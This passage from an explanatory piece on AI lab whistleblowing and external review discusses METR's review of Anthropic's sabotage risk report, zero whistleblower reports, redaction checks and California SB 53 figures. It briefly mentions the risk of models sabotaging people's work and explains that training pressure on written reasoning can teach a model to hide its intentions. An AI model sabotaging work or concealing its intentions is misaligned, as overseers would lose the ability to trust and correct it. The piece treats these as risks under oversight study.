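Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how staff use its whistleblowing channel. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that some of its models might sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or safeguards against them.

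AIWI describes this as informal information about how staff use the system. That description is generous, because the answer covers only one subject and gives no figure for other breaches of the RSP. A count of zero is also ambiguous, like Company A's ten reports, since it may mean that nobody saw a problem or that nobody dared to report one. METR does not describe any independent check of this answer.

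A good outside reviewer can ask follow-up questions that reveal mistakes in an honest company's first answer, which readers can't do with only a table of statistics. METR did this on another subject. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

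METR also compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that the redactions were reasonable. A reviewer could similarly check published whistleblowing figures against a sample of closed cases. Employees' names would stay private, though the reviewer would need the employees' consent or carefully edited files.

In the policy it published in December 2025, Anthropic commits to checking compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI noted that Anthropic had not explained what it would measure or how, and hoped that it would publish the results. In the same month, Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing outcomes either.

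Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general will publish some combined figures on whistleblower reports under SB 53. These will be harder to manipulate because they come from outside the companies. But they will leave out concerns that staff raised only internally, and because they are combined, they won't show how each company treats its whistleblowers. The act covers only a few large developers, so the attorney general may have to keep the figures very general to protect the people who reported.
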